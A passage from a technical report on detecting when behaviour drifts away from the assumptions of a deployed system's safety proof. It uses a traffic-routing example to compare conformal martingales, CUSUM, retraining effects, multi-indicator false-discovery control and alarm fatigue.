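In 1,000 streams of 2,000 observations without a change, the method without restarts gave a false alarm in 0.3% of streams and the restarted method in 0.1%, both far below the permitted 5%. The comparison of delays puts the method without restarts at a disadvantage because this betting function is aggressive. It multiplies wealth by 53 when p = 0.001 but by only 0.27 when p = 0.5, so wealth typically shrinks by about two-thirds per observation when there is no change. A less aggressive function would lose less wealth, though the delay could still grow in proportion to T.

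The restarted detector usually caught a change within about 40 observations or not at all. It adds new observations to the record it ranks later ones against, so the new behaviour eventually looks normal. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a similar limit for any detector whose false-alarm probability is at most α for every possible distribution. For any fixed number of observations before the change, there are changes that the detector catches with a probability barely above α, however long it runs. Those early observations are too few to distinguish such a change from behaviour that was always like this.

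The limit is awkward for a system whose actions change behaviour, because people may react within weeks, and there is no data on how they respond to the system's advice until it has been given. If each observation is a day, even 250 observations take more than eight months. The simulated shift is also large, whereas a fall from 60% to 50% is less than half a standard deviation of the daily rate when the correlation between drivers is 0.2.

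Ranking each new observation against a fixed sample would keep the changed behaviour out of the comparison record. But *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that the resulting p-values depend on one another because they share the sample, so the simple betting guarantee no longer applies. They also come in coarse steps, so with 30 reference days the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 3%.

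### Harmful changes and harmless ones

All these detectors react to any change that shows in the score, and many changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a test for harmful change that can run continuously. The operator chooses a measure of loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerance. Before deployment, the method uses a test sample to compute an upper confidence bound on the loss. During deployment, it keeps updating a lower confidence bound on the current loss and raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The method works with any loss that has a known maximum.

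In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on clean handwritten digits and then tested on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although this arguably looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In another experiment, three levels of fog were added to photographs, and only the thickest consistently pushed the loss past a tolerance of 5 points.

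One version of the test stays valid when behaviour keeps drifting, but it tests the average loss since deployment began. If compliance was 60% for 100 days and then fell to 50%, the average would take another 100 days to fall to 55%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at every time step, so that the newer tests exclude the old data, as in restarted betting.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of the same name that tries to adapt to mild changes instead of ignoring them. It distinguishes a change in the inputs, such as the age of a hospital's patients, from a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs, such as when a new microbe makes children sicker. One conformal martingale tracks only the inputs. When it passes a threshold, the main martingale starts to weight past cases by how much more common similar cases have become, as estimated by a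 classifier. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, either outcomes have changed for similar people or the shift in inputs is too extreme for the weights to correct. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the input martingale stays low, that points to a change in outcomes for similar people.

The researchers changed the mix of people in medical spending data after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH adapted to the change and raised none. The researchers also brightened a growing share of CIFAR-10 photographs by a growing amount. The ordinary martingale soon reacted to the mildest level. WATCH stayed below its alarm threshold at the two milder levels and raised an alarm at the most severe, when only 30% of the images were clean.

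Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly WATCH detects changes in outcomes. With a false-alarm probability of 1%, it took an average of 116 observations on medical spending data, 190 on bicycle hire and 173 on superconductors, while the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537, 603 and 803. WATCH was faster partly because it only has to show that outcomes have changed, which is easier than showing that the loss has risen, as the older test must. With an average run length of 20,000 instead of a fixed false-alarm probability, WATCH needed 102, 156 and 143 observations and the older approach needed 111, 154 and 193, so there was no real difference on bicycle hire.

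A change that WATCH can adapt to may still invalidate a safety proof. Suppose 65% of commuters and 40% of visitors comply, and commuters make up 80% of drivers, so overall compliance is 60%. When visitors rise to half the traffic, compliance falls to 52.5% and 475 cars an hour cross a bridge with a limit of 450. Commuters and visitors each behave as before, so WATCH would adjust its weights and raise no alarm.

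In a later correction, Prinster and colleagues added the assumption that the next observation may depend on which observations came before, but not on their order. Their general theorem needs this assumption, but their experiments are unaffected because the null hypothesis there makes observations independent. Drivers, however, probably give more weight to last week's slow trip than to one from last year, so a general test of this kind would need to model how drivers weigh past trips.

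### Seasons, late outcomes and faulty records

Exchangeability rarely holds for data about people. Compliance might be 65% in January, when drivers know the roads, and 57% in August, when tourists arrive. The order of the days then matters, and a conformal detector can correctly report a change every summer even though the proof, which requires at least 55%, still holds. A steady rise in compliance would also count as a change. The operator can rank each August day only among earlier August days, but then the first August has no reference data and each later one adds only 31 days. Subtracting a seasonal forecast lets the operator use more of the data, but the forecast is a second model that can also be wrong.

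Routing has the advantage that drivers respond at once. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a lender may learn of a default only months after granting the loan, and that a fraud may be discovered only after an investigation or a customer's complaint. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can use late outcomes, but its alarm is delayed accordingly. Engineers therefore often monitor the inputs, although input shifts correlate only weakly with real losses in performance.

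Faulty records can also make an input appear to shift. Leest and colleagues used data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity falls when users listen less, but also when a database error replaces their activity with zeros. They estimated the model's current F1-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by reweighting past cases, much as WATCH does. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had really changed, but by 0.16 when the database had failed. In the second case, assuming that the score had not changed gave an error of only 0.09. Adjusting for a change in behaviour can therefore be less accurate than making no adjustment if the change is in the records.

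A general test may also miss the one assumption that matters. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that turning an observation into a score can never increase the divergence between old and new behaviour, and usually reduces it. Suppose the town has 20 bridges with equal traffic, and compliance falls from 60% to 50% only at the bridge with no spare capacity, so the town's overall rate falls to 59.5%. If drivers act independently and the betting odds are the best for each case, a bettor who watches that bridge reaches 100 in about 14 minutes, while one who watches the overall rate needs almost four and a half hours. If the operator scored only the total number of trips, and that total stayed the same, no detector could find the problem.

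### Testing the proof's own assumptions

The alternative is to bet against the assumption that the proof uses. In the routing example, the proof assumes that at least 55% of drivers comply. A bettor who starts with wealth of 1 can multiply it by 0.5/0.55 for each driver who complies and by 0.5/0.45 for each who does not. The average multiplier is 1 if exactly 55% comply and below 1 if more do. Her wealth is therefore an *e-process*, meaning that its expected value is at most 1 whenever she stops, under every behaviour the assumption permits. The alarm at 1/α keeps its guarantee even if compliance moves between 57% and 65% with the seasons, as long as each driver's chance of complying, given what earlier drivers did, stays at 55% or more. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow something similar when they compare performance with a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%, instead of with past performance.

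This robustness makes detection slower. At 50% compliance, she needs about 920 responses to reach 100, four times as many as when she bet against 60%. At these odds, she also gains money only if compliance falls below about 52.5%, so detecting a smaller breach takes more cautious odds and far more responses. As before, she loses money while the assumption holds comfortably, so the operator should keep starting new bettors.

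When the same news sways many drivers, the guarantee for single responses no longer holds, and she has to bet on each day's compliance rate instead. She might multiply her wealth by 1 + (0.55 − r), where r is that rate. This is a fair or losing bet as long as the expected rate, given the earlier days, is at least 55%. With a correlation of 0.2 between drivers and average compliance at 50%, detection again takes about half a year. If bad news affects drivers for a week, the expected rate on the second day may be below 55% even though the long-run average isn't, and she may then raise a false alarm.

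A safety proof usually rests on several assumptions, and some are hard to test this way. The bridge's limit allows for chance variation from hour to hour, assuming that drivers decide more or less independently. Suppose they begin to follow a popular traffic channel, so that compliance is 70% in half the hours and 50% in the other half. The average is still 60%, so a test of the average would not detect the change, but 500 cars cross the bridge in each hour when compliance is 50%. The operator would need a separate test of how much compliance varies.

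Other assumptions are about situations that haven't happened yet. If the proof relies on drivers following advice during a flood, data from dry days can't test that directly. Some assumptions are about things the operator can't observe, such as whether a driver would have taken the recommended route without the advice.

Designers cannot write a test for an assumption they did not know they had made. If the model has no term for drivers' memory of slow trips, the list of assumptions will not include it. A general detector might still pick up its effects, which is a reason to run one alongside the specific tests. Many of its alarms will be harmless, so operators should respond to them by re-examining the model, and take emergency action only when there is evidence that an assumption of the proof has failed.

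## Why is slow change missed?

The delays calculated so far are for behaviour that changes overnight and then stays at its new level. But word about a slow route may spread over weeks, so that compliance falls gradually. A gradual fall gives a detector very little evidence at first. It also gives the operator time to retrain the model on recent data, which can hide the change altogether.

### How evidence grows during a steady drift

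Suppose the average of a daily figure is constant until some day and then moves by δ per day, while the noise keeps a variance of σ². On day i of the drift, the average has moved by δi. If the noise is normally distributed, that day's figure carries average evidence of (δi)²/(2σ²), the Kullback-Leibler divergence for a shift of that size. Adding up the first n days, and using 1² + 2² + … + n² ≈ n³/3, gives total evidence of about

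δ²n³ / (6σ²).

A detector with an average run length of γ needs evidence of about ln γ. Setting the two equal gives the delay:

n ≈ (6σ² ln γ / δ²)^(1/3).

Yakir, Krieger and Pollak (1999), in *Detecting a Change in Regression*, proved a lower limit on the delay in detecting a change of slope. For normally distributed data and large γ, no detector's worst-case delay in Pollak's sense can be much shorter than the time at which the expected evidence reaches ln γ. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended the limit to other distributions and to changes that grow exponentially.

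Because the evidence grows with the cube of time, half of it arrives in the last fifth of the delay. By the time the alarm comes, the drift has supplied only a third as much evidence as an immediate jump to the same level would have. A similar effect occurs in quantum communication, where the error rate of a link can drift. *Detectability Limits for Intra-Block Temporal Drift in Finite-Key Entanglement-Based QKD* (2026) reports that, within a fixed block of data, a linear drift moves a CUSUM statistic only half as far as a step of equal amplitude does.

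### A fall of 0.1 points a day

In the routing example with correlated drivers, the daily compliance rate has a variance of about 0.048. Let compliance start at 60% and fall by 0.1 percentage points a day, so δ = 0.001. With γ = 10,000 days, the delay is

(6 × 0.048 × 9.21 / 0.001²)^(1/3) ≈ 138 days.

Compliance falls below the proof's limit of 55% on day 50, when the detector has less than 5% of the evidence it needs. When the alarm comes on day 138, compliance is near 46% and the system has relied on an invalid proof for 88 days. Average traffic on the bridge is then 88 cars an hour over the limit. With ten hours of advice a day, the excess since day 50 comes to about 39,000 crossings. If compliance stopped falling at 50%, the level the logit formula gives for drivers who think the advice gains them nothing, the alarm would come around day 155.

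A looser false-alarm limit helps little. Accepting one false alarm a year brings the alarm forward only from day 138 to day 119. As with sudden changes, the first-order formula probably overstates the delay, but the delay grows with the cube root of the required evidence, which reduces this error too. Cutting the required evidence from 9.21 to 6, roughly the earlier correction for a sudden fall to 50%, brings the alarm forward to about day 120.

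The speed of the drift matters in a less obvious way:

| Fall in compliance | Passes 55% | Alarm | Compliance at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, to 50% | day 0 | day 88 | 50% |
| 0.25 points a day | day 20 | day 75 | 41% |
| 0.1 points a day | day 50 | day 138 | 46% |
| 0.01 points a day | day 500 | day 642 | 54% |
| 0.004 points a day | day 1,250 | day 1,184 | 55% |

The slowest drift triggers the alarm before the proof fails. A detector can therefore, in principle, catch a very slow change in time, if after three years it still compares behaviour with the original 60% compliance rate and nothing else has changed compliance. A drift of 0.01 points a day leaves the system relying on an invalid proof for the longest time, 142 days, although the breach stays small.

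### Detectors tuned to a jump

The figures above are for a detector that is given the slope of the drift. A CUSUM tuned to a sudden fall from 60% to 50% takes no account of that slope. On the normal approximation, a day's evidence for the sudden fall is negative on average until compliance has dropped to 55%, halfway between the two rates. The sum W therefore keeps returning to zero for the first 50 days, and it starts to climb only when the proof has already failed. With a threshold of 9.21, it triggers the alarm around day 144.

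That is only six days later than the limit, because 10 points happens to be close to the best jump size for this drift. But a detector tuned to a large, sudden loss of trust can miss a slow one for months. If the designers had expected a sudden fall to 40%, W would start to climb on day 100 and the alarm would come around day 166. If they had expected a fall to 30%, the alarm would come around day 204.

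*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect when medical AI degrades, recommends CUSUM for catching subtle, gradual changes. The routing example supports this advice if the designers choose a modest jump size and the detector always measures from the same expected value, but many operators change that value.

### How retraining hides the change

Suppose the operator retrains the routing model every 30 days on the previous 30 days of data. Each new model predicts the average compliance over those 30 days. As compliance falls by 0.1 points a day, the prediction is 1.5 points too high on the day of retraining and 4.5 points too high 30 days later. The next retraining brings the error back to 1.5 points. The error never exceeds 4.5 points, however far compliance has fallen.

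A monitor that uses only the current model's errors therefore gains an average of about 0.010 units of evidence a day. At that rate it would need about 900 days to reach ln 10,000, but compliance would reach zero after 600. Comparing each month with the month before works no better, because the true difference is always 3 points, while chance alone gives the measured difference a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

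Each retrained model may forecast well, but the safety proof still rests on the first model. On day 150, the forecast might be 46% while the certificate's lower bound is still 55%, and nobody will be alerted to the conflict unless someone has set up a check for it. Repeated updating does happen in practice, as with Google's flu model. If retraining reaches performative stability, the model's errors may give no sign of the change at all.

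### A fixed reference period

Economists have long monitored models against a fixed period in the past. Their usual tests for *structural change* (a change in a model's parameters) looked for a break within a finished set of data. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, pointed out that an economist who repeats such a test with each new figure will, with probability one, eventually get a false alarm. They proposed two procedures that keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period near a chosen level. The fluctuation procedure compares parameter estimates from the growing data set with those from the historical period, and the CUSUM procedure adds up forecast errors. In their simulations, the time to detection depended on the size of the change, the noise and when the break came.

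The timing matters because the classical versions of these procedures pool all the data since monitoring began. If compliance held at 60% for two years and then fell, those two years of data would dilute the fall. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) describes later methods that reduce this problem.

A fixed reference stops the comparison from drifting along with behaviour, but it has to be accurate. Knorre, Wagner and Grupe (2020), in *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions*, say that the method needs a calibration period known, or at least assumed, to be free of structural change. A system that changes behaviour by acting may have no such period. If trust starts to erode on the first day, the first month already includes some of the decline. Yakir and colleagues point out that when the baseline may itself have a trend, a slope that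 changed at the very beginning looks the same as one that never changed. A short calibration period is also noisy. In the routing example, the average of 30 days has a standard error of 4 points, and later data can't remove that error from the reference.

The other problem is oversensitivity, since people's behaviour rarely stays exactly the same. Bastian and colleagues replayed 625 German opinion polls from April 2020 to the end of 2022, using the first 62 as the reference. Four existing methods raised an alarm within 24 polls for the Christian Democrats and within 35 for the Greens, all by early October 2020. They then stopped, so they missed the much larger swings around the 2021 election.

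Bastian and colleagues instead test whether the average has moved by more than a set tolerance, and they keep monitoring after each change. Where they report both the estimated start of a change and the date of the alarm, the alarm came 13 to 105 days after the estimated start. The true delays are uncertain because the same method estimates the start. Their theory also assumes that opinion moves in steps, so a gradual change appears as a series of sudden ones.

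A tolerance reduces irrelevant alarms but also delays the useful one. In the routing example, with a tolerance of 5 points, evidence starts to accumulate only after day 50. The alarm comes around day 190, when compliance has fallen to 41%.

### The fall in US output volatility

A fixed reference also helps only if someone watches the right quantity. In the mid-1980s, the growth of US output became much steadier from quarter to quarter, which economists later called the Great Moderation. Chang-Jin Kim and Charles Nelson (1999) and Margaret McConnell and Gabriel Perez-Quiros (2000) independently dated the break to the first quarter of 1984. Economists identified the change about fifteen years after it happened, although the government had published output figures every quarter.

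McConnell and Perez-Quiros found that the variance of growth was more than four times as high before the break as after it. If quarterly growth rates were independent and normally distributed, a fourfold fall in variance would give a divergence of 0.32 per quarter. A detector tuned to this fall, with an average run length of 100 years, would have raised an alarm after about 19 quarters, around the end of 1988.

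That calculation suggests that noise explains about five of the fifteen years, but it assumes that someone had thought to monitor the variance and had guessed the size of the fall. Much of the remaining delay probably arose because economists were watching average growth, and a model of average growth could keep working while the variance around it shrank. Practical methods for live monitoring also came late to econometrics. Chu and colleagues published theirs twelve years after the break.

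Both studies treat the change as a single break, so it is not a clear example of drift. Olivier Blanchard and John Simon (2001) instead described a gradual decline that had begun by the 1950s and was interrupted in the 1970s. Even looking back over decades of data, economists could not easily tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

### Several windows and changes of slope

An operator who does not know how fast compliance might fall can compare average compliance over periods of several lengths with the fixed 60%. In the routing example, a one-week average has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so it can reveal only a large fall. A 90-day average has a standard deviation of 2.3 points and can reveal a much smaller fall, but its data are 45 days old on average.

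*Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) combines windows of all lengths above a minimum. It subtracts a larger penalty for short windows, because there are more of them and chance produces more extreme values among them. The test allows for smooth trends as well as jumps and includes a tolerance. But it is designed for a finished dataset, so using it on live data would bring back the problem of repeated testing.

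Unlike ordinary CUSUM, a detector built for a change of slope has to keep a separate total for each possible starting day, because the expected drop in compliance depends on when the drift began. A drift that began 100 days ago should have lowered compliance by 10 points today, while one that began 20 days ago should have lowered it by only 2. Liang and colleagues show that a new observation can move the most likely start to an earlier day. They limit the calculation to recent starting days, but the window must be at least about as long as the detection delay. With a 30-day window in the routing example, the average evidence would not reach the threshold before compliance fell to zero.

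The slope is usually unknown. Yakir and colleagues propose estimating today's average with yesterday's observation, and they prove that this reaches the limit on detection speed as γ grows, for any drift that keeps increasing suitably fast. This is of little help to the routing operator, because a single day's rate is so noisy that the detector's evidence is negative on average until compliance has fallen by one standard deviation, or 22 points. That takes 219 days, and the alarm comes around day 280. Averaging more days would give a better estimate. A plain CUSUM with a modest jump size would also do better, coming within 4% of the limit in this example.

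### Limits on total departure and scheduled re-verification

Retraining becomes less dangerous if the operator limits the total distance the current model may move from the verified one. Limiting each update separately is not enough. In the routing example, a 5-point limit on how much each update may change predicted compliance would never stop the slide, because each monthly update changes it by only 3 points.

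Suppose the operator estimates compliance from the last 90 days and requires re-verification once the estimate drops below 57%. During the slide, this happens around day 75, when actual compliance is 52.5%. That is far sooner than day 138, but the rule also causes false alarms, because the estimate is below 57% about one-tenth of the time even if compliance stays at 60%.

Scheduled re-verification doesn't depend on an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested authorising systems for limited periods, after which the operator would have to show again that the proof's assumptions hold. Whether this catches slow change depends heavily on what evidence the operator must provide. On day 90 of the slide, actual compliance is 51%, but the 90-day average is still expected to be 55.5%. If the operator only has to show that the average exceeds 55%, the certificate would probably be renewed.

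If the review instead requires an average of at least 58%, to leave a margin for error, the probability that it refuses renewal on day 90 is about 86%. It also refuses renewal about 19% of the time when compliance is still 60%, which with quarterly reviews means a needless refusal about every 16 months. The operator could estimate current compliance by fitting a trend line to the 90 days. This removes the lag but doubles the standard error to 4.6 points. With a margin widened to match, the review would refuse more than half of all renewals even if nothing had changed.

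## How are false alarms controlled when many indicators are watched?

The routing operator has mostly watched the overall compliance rate, which can hide a drop in compliance at a single bridge. Tracking compliance separately for each combination of the town's 20 bridges, ten hours of the day and five kinds of driver produces 1,000 indicators.

Suppose an operator watches 1,000 indicators, each with its own detector whose average run length (the expected time to a false alarm) is 10,000 days. If the indicators are independent, the operator gets a false alarm about every ten days and has only a 5% chance of going 30 days without one. Even if the detectors also catch one real invalidation every year, about 97% of alarms will be false.

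### The cost of adding indicators

The simplest way to control false alarms is to divide the allowance equally among the indicators. For the whole set to give one false alarm in 10,000 days, each indicator needs an average run length of 10 million days, which raises ln γ from 9.2 to 16.1. If each indicator is as noisy as the daily rate for correlated drivers, the first-order delay rises from 88 days to about 155. At 50 excess cars an hour and ten hours of advice a day, the extra delay of about 67 days adds about 33,000 crossings above the limit.

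The delay in detecting a change grows with the logarithm of the number of indicators. Each tenfold increase, whether from one to ten or from 100 to 1,000, adds 22 days.

### Pooling the evidence

Dividing the false-alarm allowance among indicators works well when only one indicator changes. If drivers all over town lose trust, many indicators change at once, and the operator can add up their evidence. Ten independent indicators that change together provide ten times as much evidence per day as one, so an operator who knew which ten to watch would need only about nine days. An operator who doesn't know has to allow for about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. This adds the logarithm of that number, about 54, to the required evidence and increases the delay to about 61 days.

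Running a CUSUM for every set is impractical, so Halme and Koivunen review detectors that need less computation. One adds up the W totals from each indicator's own CUSUM, which works even if the indicators change on different days. But unchanged indicators also contribute to the sum. If we treat W as a continuous random motion, its mean and standard deviation for an unchanged indicator are both about 1. The sum for 1,000 unchanged indicators therefore has a mean of about 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. A single changed indicator adds 0.104 a day, so it takes about 300 days to raise the sum by one standard deviation. If half the indicators change, the sum rises by that much within a day.

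Using only the largest W avoids this noise. It amounts to dividing the allowance, so it works well when few indicators change but wastes evidence when many do. Yao Xie and David Siegmund proposed a compromise that assumes each indicator has changed with probability p. An indicator with evidence z contributes ln(1 − p + peᶻ) to the total. With p = 0.1, evidence of 1 contributes only 0.16, while evidence of 10 contributes 7.7.

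Halme and Koivunen compared six detectors on 100 simulated streams, of which 1, 25, 50 or all 100 changed, with the same total divergence in every case. Detectors that discount weak evidence were fastest when one stream changed, but their advantage shrank as more streams changed. A detector that estimates all the new averages together and shrinks the estimates towards zero did better when many streams changed. An operator who can't predict which kind of reaction to expect could run one detector of each type. Splitting the false-alarm allowance between the two adds only ln 2 to the required evidence.

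Estimating many new values at once can slow detection. In *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (Malinas, Song and colleagues, 2025), the delay depends on the divergence between the new and old behaviour minus the divergence between the new behaviour and its estimate. The second term does not vanish when the number of variables is comparable to the number of observations used for the estimate. With 1,000 indicators and daily data, an accurate estimate would need far more than 1,000 days.

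A pooled alarm also doesn't show which indicator has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that when streams are independent, identifying a changed stream requires enough evidence from that stream itself. In their simulations with 50 streams, pooled detectors usually raised an alarm sooner than detectors that had to identify the changed streams. An operator who needs to know which assumption of the proof has failed therefore has to wait longer.

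### Limiting the share of false alarms

An operator who investigates 20 real changes loses little by also investigating one false alarm. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, where the share counts as zero if there are no alarms. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced it in 1995 for large sets of tests.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas adapt it to continuous monitoring. Their procedure gives each indicator an e-detector, the combined wealth of bettors who start afresh at every observation. With K indicators and an error level α, it repeats four steps every day:

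1. For each indicator, add one unit to the wealth M for a new bettor, then multiply by the day's evidence ratio L. In symbols, Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)Lₜ.
2. Rank the indicators from the largest M to the smallest.
3. Find the largest r for which the r-th value is at least K/(αr).
4. Declare that the top r indicators have changed, or none if no r qualifies.

With 1,000 indicators and α = 1/10,000 per day, the threshold is 10 million for r = 1, 5 million for r = 2, 3.3 million for r = 3 and 2.5 million for r = 4. Suppose the four largest values are 12, 4, 3.5 and 2 million. The second value is below 5 million, but the third is above 3.3 million, so the procedure declares three changes.

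The threshold falls as more indicators change. In the routing example, the first-order delay is about 133 days instead of 155 if ten indicators change together, and about 111 days if 100 do.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the procedure on 100 simulated streams over 400 observations. Some streams shifted by half a standard deviation. They measured delay as the average number of observations needed to identify 80% of the shifted streams.

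| Procedure | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Equally divided allowance | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Ranking procedure above | 3% | 85 | 77 |

### Error rates over an unlimited period

If nothing ever changes, the first alarm is certain to be false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas conclude that no detector with a finite average run length can keep either the false discovery rate or the probability of at least one false alarm below 100% for an operator who is free to stop at that alarm. A longer average run length only delays the false alarm.

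A method can limit the false discovery rate on every date fixed in advance, but operators act on alarms when they come. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated a method by Axel Gandy and Din-Houn Lau that is designed to keep the rate at or below 5% on each date. When nothing changed, the rate was about 5% after 100, 200 and 400 observations, but 91% of the runs had at least one false alarm by the end. When half the streams changed at observation 251, the false discovery rate in the first report was 82%.

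An alternative proposal is to limit *error over patience*, which is the false discovery rate at the time of reporting divided by the expected monitoring time. The ranking procedure keeps this ratio at or below α. With α = 1/10,000 per day, the false discovery rate is at most 5% if the expected monitoring time is 500 days, and at most 50% if it is 5,000 days. The procedure also guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α.

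A stricter version replaces the e-detectors with e-processes, the bets whose expected wealth stays at or below 1 under permitted behaviour. It limits the false discovery rate no matter when the operator stops, but later bettors must start with less money. If the bettor who starts on day j gets 1/(j(j + 1)) of a unit, detecting a change on day 1,000 may take 13.8 more units of evidence, or another 133 days in the routing example. Halme and Koivunen describe a similar drawback in older methods, which raise their thresholds over time.

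*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) limits the probability of a false alarm within a moving window. Keeping that probability at 5% in any 30-day window would require an average run length (the mean time to a false alarm) of about 585 days across all indicators combined. With 1,000 independent indicators, the first-order estimate of the detection delay is then about 127 days. The method sets its thresholds by simulation, so its guarantee depends on a good model of unchanged behaviour.

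### Indicators that move together

Social indicators often respond to the same news. In the extreme case where all 1,000 are identical, false alarms come every 10,000 days instead of every ten, but all 1,000 detectors go off at once, and the operator may mistake this for overwhelming evidence. The false discovery rate is an average, so it may not reveal such clustering. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) notes that even weak dependence can change how much the share of alarms that are false varies, without changing its average.

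Dependence between tests can also invalidate a guarantee. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) says it can raise the false discovery rate of Benjamini and Hochberg's original procedure by a factor of up to about ln K, where K is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a nominal rate of 5% could become about 35%. Many methods for tests that arrive one after another need independence or a particular form of positive dependence, which *e-GAI* (2025) calls rare in practice.

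Procedures based on bets allow indicators to depend on each other, though they usually detect fewer changes than methods with stronger assumptions when those assumptions hold. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations with a correlation of 0.5 between streams, the false discovery rate stayed well below 5%. However, each bet must be fair to someone who has seen all the indicators. If today's complaints predict tomorrow's compliance, odds based only on past compliance may not be fair, and the guarantee can fail.

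Related indicators can also help. Suppose town-wide news affects compliance equally at all 20 bridges and is the only source of correlation. The operator can then subtract the average compliance rate at the other 19 bridges from the rate at the critical bridge. With 10,000 drivers a day at each bridge, a fall from 60% to 50% at the critical bridge alone would be detectable within a day. A town-wide fall would cancel out, so the operator would still need to watch the overall rate.

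### Indicators chosen after the fact

After an incident, analysts may search old records for an indicator that gave a warning. A test at the 1% level will flag about ten of every 1,000 unchanged indicators by chance. The analysts therefore have to correct for every indicator they could have picked, including those they leave out of their report.

The same problem arises in multiverse analysis, where researchers analyse one dataset in many defensible ways. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out that e-values, single measurements of betting wealth, limit the false discovery rate for any number of tests, even when the tests depend on one another. Researchers must still include all the tests. Alternatively, they can test a newly suggested indicator on fresh data, with a bettor who starts on the day they choose it.

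Adding indicators one by one, instead of listing them all at the start, makes detection slower for the later ones. If the j-th indicator gets 1/(j(j + 1)) of the false-alarm allowance, the total stays within the limit however long the list becomes. But the 1,000th indicator gets about a millionth of the allowance, instead of the thousandth it would get from an equal split among 1,000 indicators, and this raises its first-order delay from 155 days to 221.

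### Alarm fatigue

People may ignore real alarms after too many false ones. The best measurements of this effect come from medicine, where software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them of recommended care. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians and about 1.6 million alerts. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

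One study of clinical reminders found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a reminder simply because it had been in use for longer, although that test covered only six new reminders. It cites an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode. The evidence is observational, and clinicians often have good reasons to override an alert, so a low acceptance rate does not show how many important warnings they missed.

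Ignoring alarms delays the response to real changes. If the routing staff act on half of all alarms and restart the detector after dismissing the rest, they need two alarms on average before they act on a real change. A detector with a delay of 88 days then leads to action after an average of 176 days. Dividing the allowance among 1,000 indicators gives a delay of 155 days, which is better if the staff act on all of the rarer alarms. On these assumptions, dividing the allowance is worthwhile if frequent false alarms would otherwise push the response rate below about 57%. The typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

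The findings on repeats suggest that operators should not keep raising the same alarm. They can avoid this by recording that staff are already investigating, rather than by resetting the indicator's baseline, which could hide a slow change.

Designers can also be more selective about what triggers an alarm. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which reduced alerts by 75%.

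### Ranking indicators by their role in the proof

A safety proof can help designers choose which indicators need alarms. For each indicator, the verifier can compute how far it may move before the proof fails. If the proof holds for every possible value, the indicator does not need an alarm. Designers can rank the others by how small their margin is, how quickly people's behaviour could use it up, and how much harm would follow.

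In the routing example, suppose 19 of the 20 bridges could carry all their traffic even if nobody complied. That removes 950 of the 1,000 indicators. At the critical bridge, the proof uses only the overall compliance rate for each hour, not separate rates for the five kinds of driver, so ten indicators remain. The proof also assumes a maximum number of drivers and limited variation from hour to hour, and each assumption needs its own indicator. With these twelve indicators, the first-order delay for an hourly rate is about 112 days instead of 155.

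The operator has a reason to keep watching the other 990 indicators, because the designers may have overlooked an assumption. The indicators need not have equal shares of the false-alarm allowance. Halme and Koivunen describe detectors that give possible changes weights that add up to 1, and set lower thresholds for changes with more weight. If the twelve indicators share half the allowance and the other 990 share the rest, the delay is about 119 days for the twelve and 161 days for the others.

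## How can one tell whether the system's own actions caused the change?

The operator learns from an alarm that compliance has fallen, but not whether the system's own advice caused the drop (performative drift) or something else did (external drift). The bridge carries too many cars either way, so the operator should protect it first and then look for the cause, which determines what repair might work. If people stopped complying because the detours were slow, better detours may win them back or at least stop the decline, but changing the advice will not help if the drop comes from festival visitors who ignore all advice.

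Retraining can also fail to catch up with performative drift. Suppose there are two detours, and the system sends everyone to the one that had higher compliance last month. The crowd slows that detour, and compliance falls from 60% to 50%. Meanwhile, drivers regain trust in the other detour, until 60% would take it if told to. The retrained system switches to that detour, and compliance falls there too. Every month the model predicts 60% and compliance ends at 50%, however often the operator retrains it.

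If an equal split between the detours kept compliance at 55% on both, a model that predicted 55% and led to that split would be performatively stable, meaning that retraining would not change it. The bridge would then carry 450 cars, exactly its limit.

### Similar shifts with different causes

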